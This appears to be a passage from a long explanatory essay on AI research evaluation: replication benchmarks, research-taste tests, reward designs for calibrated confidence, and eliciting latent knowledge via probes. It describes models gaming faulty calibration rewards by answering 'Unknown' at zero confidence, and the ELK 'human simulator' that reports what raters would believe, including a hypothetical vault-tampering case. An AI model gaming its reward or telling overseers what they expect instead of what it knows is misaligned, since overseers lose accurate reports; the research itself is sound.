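*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) asked agents to replicate 39 SCORE claims that people had already tested on new data. Of these, 20 had replicated and 19 had not, so an agent that called everything a success would be right only 51% of the time. In the main test, the agents received the new data and the human team's code. They had to plan the analysis, translate the code into Python where necessary, run it and decide whether the claim had met the criteria.

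GPT-5 agreed with the human team on 76.9% of the claims, o3 on 66.7%, GPT-4o on 61.5% and GPT-5-mini on 48.7%. These are older models, and with only 39 claims the margin of error is wide (about 62% to 87% for GPT-5). Still, 76.9% is not impressive for an agent whose data contained the answer. SCORE's best human forecasts did about as well on a similar set of claims without any new data.

The main difficulty was getting correct results and interpreting them, rather than running the code. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating the code into Python made it run more reliably but sometimes changed the numbers. Agents also misread correct output. GPT-5's verdicts became less accurate when it had to write the code itself.

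The agents were worst at finding new data. For 19 observational studies whose replication data were on the web, GPT-5 found at least one of the required sources 63% of the time and all of them 16% of the time. The scoring accepted only the sources that the human team had used, so agents got no credit for finding a different but suitable dataset. Replicating the experiments required recruiting new participants, so searching could not have helped.

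### Errors that a rerun repeats

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth is much lower in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. Politicians cited the result in debates about austerity. Kubota and colleagues recount how a graduate student replicating the work later traced the result to a spreadsheet error, the selective exclusion of some observations and an unusual way of weighting countries. An agent that only reran the spreadsheet would have reproduced the error, because finding it required asking whether the calculation made sense.

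Simple arithmetic catches some errors without any language model. A test called GRIM checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people answer a question in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05. An average of 3.48 is impossible because the answers would add up to 69.6, which is not a whole number. But failing the test doesn't show whether the cause is a typo, a missing participant or fraud, and invented data can pass it.

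Language models can look for less mechanical errors by comparing what a paper describes with what its code does. When an agent's results differed from the original, Kohler and colleagues had another model compare the two programs and name the cause. People audited a sample and agreed that 49 of 53 flagged differences were meaningful. The model did much worse at identifying who was responsible for a difference. People confirmed its explanation in 33 of 49 cases, rejected it in 6 and could not decide in 10.

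The most common explanation for a different result was that the paper had described its code badly. One paper, for example, did not say how its data recorded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly chose 200. The omission is a fault in the paper, but it does not make the finding wrong. The audit also cannot show how many errors the system missed, because it covered only rebuilt results that differed from the originals.

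Measuring how many errors a model misses requires papers whose errors are already known. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it alleged matched a known one. At those rates, a reader would have to check about 315 allegations to find 19 of the 91 errors. Some of the other 296 may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, so 93.9% is an upper limit on the share of false alarms. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

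People working with models do not automatically make up for this weakness. Kubota and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues that compared human teams, AI-assisted teams and AI-led teams. The AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding errors in code and data, especially when the code ran properly but handled the data in a way that made no sense. Kubota and colleagues hope that running the code and studying the output will help. It should help with code that crashes or gives odd numbers, but rerunning Reinhart and Rogoff's analysis would have shown nothing odd.

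### Retracted papers

Sometimes other people have already found the error and the journal has retracted the paper. A model can't learn this from the paper's text alone, but it might have seen reports of the retraction in training or be able to look the paper up. In 2025, Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 prominent papers 30 times each. All of the papers had been retracted or had raised similar concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

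The researchers then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. Some of those answers may have been right, since a retraction does not prove every statement in a paper false. The model's failure to mention the retractions is harder to excuse. It resembles the result with implanted facts, where warning a model that a document was false did little to stop it from absorbing the document's claims. GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and a current assistant with web search could check a database of retractions before answering.

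### Models as peer reviewers

In 2025, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, used a model to suggest how human reviewers could make vague or mistaken comments more useful in a random selection of peer reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further for its 2026 conference and added a clearly labelled, model-written review without a score alongside the human reviews.

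Neither arrangement let a model decide which papers to accept. Reviewers' willingness to take advice shows that they found it helpful, but their revised reviews may not have been more accurate. Agreement with the human decision would also be a poor test of accuracy, because two NeurIPS committees would have agreed on only about half of the accepted papers.

### TASTE

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can judge research before anyone has done it. They looked at research in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Anthropic, where two of them work, would like to automate some of this research, and a system that generates thousands of ideas needs a way to pick the good ones.

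Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks on a safety measure that existing tests do not cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues therefore kept pairs that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. That researcher's preference counted as the right answer for the pair. On the 85 pairs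 where the comparison was possible, scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with this answer 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored between about 41% and just under 60%, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any of them from guessing.

Part of the difficulty was that the models often ignored an instruction, also given to the researchers, not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications were based on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability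 by as much as 25 points.

### What 92 pairs can show

Someone who tosses a coin for each of 92 pairs will usually get about half of them right. The range that contains 95% of such scores is

0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.25/92) = 0.50 ± 0.10

Fable 5's 60% is therefore at the edge of the range expected from guessing. It was also the best score among 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% or more roughly half the time. The true range is wider, because many pairs share a proposal and a model that misjudges one proposal may get several pairs wrong.

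Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Improvement in both formats makes luck a less likely explanation, but both use the same pairs. Its lead also depended on the prompt. In a related test, Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' instructions, while Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 66% with the instructions and examples of the researchers' preferences. Models often used such examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is not the skill people want to automate.

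The seventeen-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better established, at about two and a half times the standard error if the pairs were independent. Scores below 50% need more caution, because random guessing can produce a score in the low forties. If a model stayed below 50% on many more pairs, it would be reliably choosing what the researchers dislike, and reversing its answers would give better predictions.

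### Is expert agreement a fair standard?

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with the same probability p, making unrelated mistakes. Agreement of 77% then implies

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, so p ≈ 0.87

A perfect judge would then score 87% on TASTE. By the same reasoning, a model that scores 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. So noisy labels make the models look only slightly less skilled than they are.

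That calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated and that "better" has a definite meaning, and both assumptions are doubtful. All ten researchers came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, and may share fashions that the wider field does not. If so, a model would lose points for rejecting those fashions.

In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. Running the experiment could settle many of those. It could not settle the 21% that arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

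A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Research funders usually give proposals more thought than that.

Expert agreement is a reasonable standard for a model meant to substitute for an expert's quick feedback, but a poor standard for the value of research. The filtering also makes this standard look more reliable than it is. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which a researcher felt sure. Experts agreed so rarely on the original pairs that a model could hardly have learned a common standard from them.

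### Judging value by what happens next

*TastyBench* (2025) uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, rather than expert judgement, to measure its value. Its developers were confident that the leading models of the time did not have superhuman taste in research, but hesitated to call the models worse than people because the measure is flawed. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including that the authors are famous or that the paper is wrong.

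*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the work published in those areas in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well a model predicts what a field will do, whether or not the field chooses wisely. A good proposal that nobody pursued would score badly, as would a warning that a popular method is a dead end.

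In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose which experiments to run and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. Sherburn compared how much computing power each model needed to match the best expert attempt's score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

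The leading models' advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured by the computing power they save, but only about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration, when measured by their final scores. Saving computing power and finding a better solution are different achievements, so the apparent speed of progress depends on which one is measured.

TasteVal and TASTE used different models and tested different parts of a researcher's work, so good results on one are compatible with poor results on the other. In TasteVal, the problem was fixed and the model got feedback from each experiment on whether its last idea had worked. In TASTE, a model had to compare ideas that nobody had tried, often about different problems, and it got no feedback on its answers.

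## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Base models are often well calibrated, at least on questions with short factual answers. Ordinary post-training tends to make them less calibrated, but since 2025 several teams have designed rewards that restore some of the lost calibration.

### How base models become calibrated

On a multiple-choice question, a base model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D show how confident it is in each answer. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues also asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. They found that large base models' probabilities were often close to how often the answers were correct. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that reinforcement learning made it less so. In this kind of post-training,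 a model tries out answers and the training software makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's comparison of the model before and after reinforcement learning.

Most questions are not multiple choice. When someone asks for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one wording understates its confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence by asking a model each question 50 times and grouping the responses by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answers are right 70% of the time when its confidence in them is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

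The text-prediction loss has no term for confidence, but it indirectly favours calibration. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its most common answer to each question in some group, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this probability is −0.6 × ln(0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.3) = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, but do not prove, that training finds such easy improvements.

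To make the adjustment, a model has to change the probability of every wording of an answer, starting with the first token. So before it writes anything, it must be able to predict which answer it will probably give. This should be easy for questions about capital cities and hard for long calculations.

More than 650 experiments supported the theory, using trivia and mathematics questions and models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they were poorly calibrated. On grade-school problems, they were underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of their answers.

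Base models, however, learn to match text, and the theory assumes that the test questions and their answers resemble the training data. A base model can match that data perfectly by repeating the Great Wall myth as often as people do. Trivia sets contain few questions where common opinion is wrong, so good calibration on them shows little about a model's calibration on such questions.

A calibrated model can still write many falsehoods. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it will give each date a probability of about 1/365, so almost any date it writes will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

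### Why right-or-wrong rewards make models overconfident

To train models to reason, developers commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If a question has two possible answers, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, a model minimizes the text-prediction loss by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Under the 0-or-1 reward, a model that samples answers at those rates gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always gives the more likely answer gets 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model to repeat that answer, so its confidence, measured by repeated sampling, approaches 100% even though the answer has only a 60% chance of being right.

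Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained on example answers were both better calibrated than a version also trained to favour higher-rated answers.

The right-or-wrong reward also favors guessing over admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so writing "100% confident" after every guess doesn't lower it. Kalai and colleagues point out that the tests developers use to compare models have the same flaw. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

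They propose that tests announce a penalty for errors. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

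Kalai and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of their paper in *Nature*. They gave 4,326 obscure factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even when told that declining to answer would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, every model scored lower than it would have by declining every question. So at the 75% setting, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

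The same study shows why developers might hesitate to fix the problem. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the model lower with this method than without it.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

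Developers can also train the number a model writes. In the method described by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

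reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model receives 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p. On average, that comes to

expected reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is greatest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The model therefore does best to state its confidence honestly, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If two candidate answers have chances of 60% and 30%, their expected rewards with honest confidence are 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty about the likelier one gives only 0.20.

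The bonus for a right answer is essential because, without it, a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to do this, giving empty or trivial answers and getting nothing right.

The bonus must also be large enough that a right answer never earns less than a wrong one. A bonus of 1 is enough with the Brier penalty, because a model that states a confidence of 0 and is right incurs the largest possible penalty, 1, which the bonus cancels. It is not enough if developers double the squared penalty or replace it with the logarithmic loss used to train base models, which has no upper limit. The table shows the expected reward for a model that states its confidence honestly.

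| Chance that the answer is right | Squared penalty (RLCR) | Squared penalty, doubled | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known to be wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.5 + ln(0.5) = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0, which scores 0. This holds whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

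Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a guessing game with five options, where the model could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave the invalid answer nearly every time and was never right, while the one trained with the squared penalty was right 34.4% of the time. The flaw in the reward did less harm on a more realistic set of questions, where the logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%.

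### How much calibration improved

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two passages. Each question came with eight passages. The researchers removed one of the two necessary passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

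They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the absolute gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. (The calibration error in the Brier score squares the gaps instead.) They also tested the models on six unfamiliar sets of questions, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

| Model | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: expected calibration error | HotpotQA: Brier score | Unfamiliar tests: right answers | Unfamiliar tests: expected calibration error | Unfamiliar tests: Brier score |
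|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model rating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The base model's poor scores need not contradict Nakkiran's results. Nakkiran's team measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer, whereas here the model had to write a number, and nothing in a base model's training ties such a number to how often the model is right.

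The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%, so its expected calibration error of 0.37 equals the share of questions it got wrong. RLCR reduced this error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Most of that improvement came from the model no longer overstating its confidence, rather than from recognising which answers were wrong. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21. The RLCR model did learn to tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Given one of each, it had stated higher confidence in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, the rate expected by chance, for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

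On the unfamiliar tests, RLCR more than halved the expected calibration error, from 0.46 to 0.21. The error is still large, and the Brier score of 0.21 is not far below the 0.25 that a model would get by always writing "50%". Damani and colleagues also found that the model's confidence in answers that could not all be right often added up to more than 100%.

A second model that rated the answers did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but somewhat worse on the unfamiliar tests. This approach also requires developers to train and run two models. Asking the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyze uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

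The benefit also varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 had an expected calibration error of 0.09 when trained with RLCR, compared with 0.38 when trained with the right-or-wrong reward. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

Many questions have more than one plausible answer, and a confidence in one answer gives no information about the others. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. On a set of medical cases, a model trained this way listed an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses among three suggestions, while three separate attempts by a model trained on single answers averaged 0.65. But the multi-answer model's top suggestion was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

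### When the reward makes giving up pay

Damani and colleagues saw models exploit a faulty reward only in the guessing game and when they removed the bonus for right answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues trained three small models with various rewards and showed that models can also exploit a faulty reward on ordinary questions with the bonus in place. The table shows how often one of the three, Qwen 2.5 3B, answered correctly on HotpotQA questions with some passages missing and on the easier part of DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

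| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easier part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| Squared penalty, doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones. The reward explains this pattern, because an answer with honestly stated confidence earns a negative reward on average when its chance of being right is below 50%. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. It got almost no DeepMath problems right.

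An answer of "Unknown" can be useful when a model can't answer correctly, but this model also gave it for many questions that it could have answered correctly. A developer who checked only calibration might miss this, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. A developer could also miss it by testing on the wrong questions, because the same two rewards did much less damage on another set of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA with all its passages.

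Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this. A model must get the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly, and a right answer must get at least as much reward as a wrong one, even at the lowest confidence the model can state. RLCR's original reward meets both conditions. Developers can also shrink the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its size, which preserved accuracy in the experiments, and rule out confidences very close to 0 or 1.

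Safe rewards are closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Suppose such a test has a random threshold t, with probability density proportional to 1 − t, and counts the model as answering only if its stated confidence q exceeds t. The model's average score then equals the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

Even a reward that makes honesty the best policy does not guarantee good calibration, because training may stop well short of the best possible behaviour. Tan and colleagues compared several such rewards, which differed in how heavily they penalised overconfidence and underconfidence. Models generally became more overconfident under rewards that were more lenient towards overconfidence.

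### Rating the reasoning as well as the answer

Models trained with RLCR remain overconfident on unfamiliar subjects. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) tries to reduce this overconfidence by having the model state both its confidence in its answer, q, and its confidence that its reasoning is sound, r. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is right, or minus a multiple of r² when it is wrong. The model therefore loses reward if it is confident in a right answer but not in the reasoning behind it, or confident in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

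Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. On those subjects, their method lowered the expected calibration error compared with RLCR, from 0.20 to 0.16 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 in Qwen3-8B, with slightly higher accuracy in both. The Brier score improved from 0.26 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.28 to 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is still slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always writing "50%".

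The extra penalties also mean that a model no longer earns the highest reward by stating its true confidence. If both multiples are 1, the best confidence to state for an answer with an even chance of being right is 0.4, not 0.5. Stating lower confidence improves an overconfident model's scores even if the model is no better at recognising its mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 54% of the time under both methods. For Qwen3-8B this share rose from 66% to 69%, so that model became slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

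### From a model's own answers to other people's claims

These experiments show that developers can train a small model to state better-calibrated confidence in its own answers when the questions have known answers. In principle, developers could use the same reward for human claims by asking the model whether a claim is true and scoring its "yes" or "no" together with its stated confidence. Finding enough disputed claims with trustworthy verdicts would be difficult, and wrong labels would train the model to be confident in the labellers' mistakes.

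Calibration on a model's own answers may not carry over to human claims. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies a bias that may be weaker or absent when the answer is someone else's. Human claims also come with arguments, and people often choose them because they are surprising or controversial. Even without these differences, RLCR's expected calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other questions with known answers.

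Models already in use have had mixed results. Most of the models in Vivalt's study of economics experiments estimated their own uncertainty well, so models can be well calibrated on some unsettled research questions. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, rated political claims as far more misleading than they were. The tests used different models and different questions, so they cannot show whether the model or the question matters more.

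Calibration also differs between companies' models on questions with known answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well AI agents find answers in "clean" and "buried" evidence conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. In the clean condition, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidences and was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one. A user could correct the average gap by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% as about 83%, but still could not tell which answers to doubt.

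*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. It had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally gave better results, but newer models were not always better calibrated. Knowing more of the answers can also lower a Brier score, so the ranking partly reflects knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, was overconfident on Kalai's obscure factual questions, which suggests that no single correction would suit every kind of question.

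Open mathematical conjectures are human claims whose truth nobody yet knows. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and state its chance for each. An audit removed 13, and the model then tried to resolve the other 87. When a conjecture it resolved was paired with one it did not, the model had given the resolved one the higher chance 71% of the time. This is a respectable result, because the model had already left out the conjectures it considered hardest. But the model was estimating whether it could settle each conjecture, not whether the conjecture was true, and it may be unable to prove a conjecture that is almost certainly true.

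## Training signals for truth beyond human opinion

A reward such as RLCR's teaches a model to match its stated confidence to the chance that its answer agrees with the one the developers count as correct. For most human claims, that correct answer is someone's judgment, so the model learns to predict people's judgments.

### What wrong labels teach

Suppose developers collect 1,000 claims about dietary supplements, half of them true. Human raters accept all 500 true claims, but also 100 false ones because they cite an impressive-sounding study that the raters don't have time to read. The developers then train a model to state the probability that each claim is true, using the Brier score to compare its answers with the raters' labels.

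| What the model learns to state | Brier score against the labels | Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for true claims, 0 for false ones | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 for true claims, 0.2 for false ones | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 for claims the raters accept, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0.10 |

The truthful model gets the worst score against the labels. A model that recognises false claims but can't predict which ones will fool the raters scores best by giving each false claim a 0.2 probability of being true, since 20% of them are labelled "true". If it can also recognise the impressive-sounding studies that fool the raters, it scores best by copying the raters exactly. It is then perfectly calibrated to the labels, so a test on new labels from the same raters would find nothing wrong. But only 500 of the 600 claims it rates as certainly true are true.

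Hiring more raters helps if different claims fool different people. If each rater independently accepts 20% of the false claims, a majority vote of five accepts only about 6%. But if the same 20% fool everyone, as happens with a coherent error, a majority vote still accepts 20%, however many raters there are.

### The human simulator

Even perfect labels may not be enough. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted footage looks best. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict the footage correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, even though a person watching the footage could not see it.

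The developers would like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They therefore add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions, and train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters could come out of this training:

- a direct translator, which converts the system's own picture of the vault into an answer;
- a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude.

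In the simple cases, people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same reward. They differ only when the camera footage is misleading. If the raters make any mistakes, the human simulator gets more reward because it reproduces them. The model that copies the raters of supplement claims is a human simulator in this sense.

The simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so one proposal for penalising it was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and answer with a randomly chosen possibility that a human viewer would consider. Its answers would vary as required without being any more truthful.

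Christiano and colleagues were looking for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible way it could fail. Their argument does not show that real models become human simulators. When the labels contain no mistakes, the reward does not favor either reporter, and Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip. Researchers have tried to get around the problem by reading the model's internal representations directly, or by finding a source of verdicts other than people.

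### Reading truth from activations

In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find what a model treats as true without any labels. They wrote each question in two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and recorded the model's internal activations for both. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe gives the two versions p and q, its loss is

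loss = (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its opposite should. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by simply giving both versions 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly.

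Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many features besides truth satisfy this loss. If a text mentions that Alice thinks the answer is yes, "Alice agrees with this version" is true of one version and false of the other. They proved that any such yes-or-no feature can achieve a low loss. When they added a character's opinions to the texts, the probe often tracked those opinions instead of the truth. "Most people would agree with this version" also satisfies the loss, so the method does not rule out the human simulator.

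In 2023, Marks and Tegmark instead trained probes on labelled statements with undisputed answers, such as which country a city is in. True and false statements lay in different directions in the activations, and a probe trained on one topic often worked on others. But truth and human opinion agree on undisputed statements. Christiano and colleagues had already shown that training on such statements and expecting the probe to work on disputed claims could fail.

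Levinstein and Herrmann found that some early probes failed on sentences containing the word "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found where this failure arises by training a probe at every layer, or processing stage, of four small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, rating the false ones above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early layers do not seem to separate whether a sentence is true from whether it contains a "not".

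Statements that needed several steps, such as a sum with three operations or a count of how many listed cities are in Germany, were harder. The difference between true and false appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on one task became much less reliable on tasks with a few more steps. Merely instructing the model to assess correctness also changed the direction the probe found. Poulis and colleagues also cite a finding by Schouten and colleagues that adding a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. That would matter for scientific claims, which usually come with supporting arguments.

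All of Poulis's statements have undisputed answers too, so the tests can't show what a probe tracks when people are wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and cautions that the probes may be measuring something other than truth. The best evidence on this point comes from Slocum's implanted facts, which the model's activations usually represented as true. A probe may therefore detect when a model repeats an error it has the information to reject, but it can't help much when the training text has led the model to represent the error as true.

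### Training on what happened next

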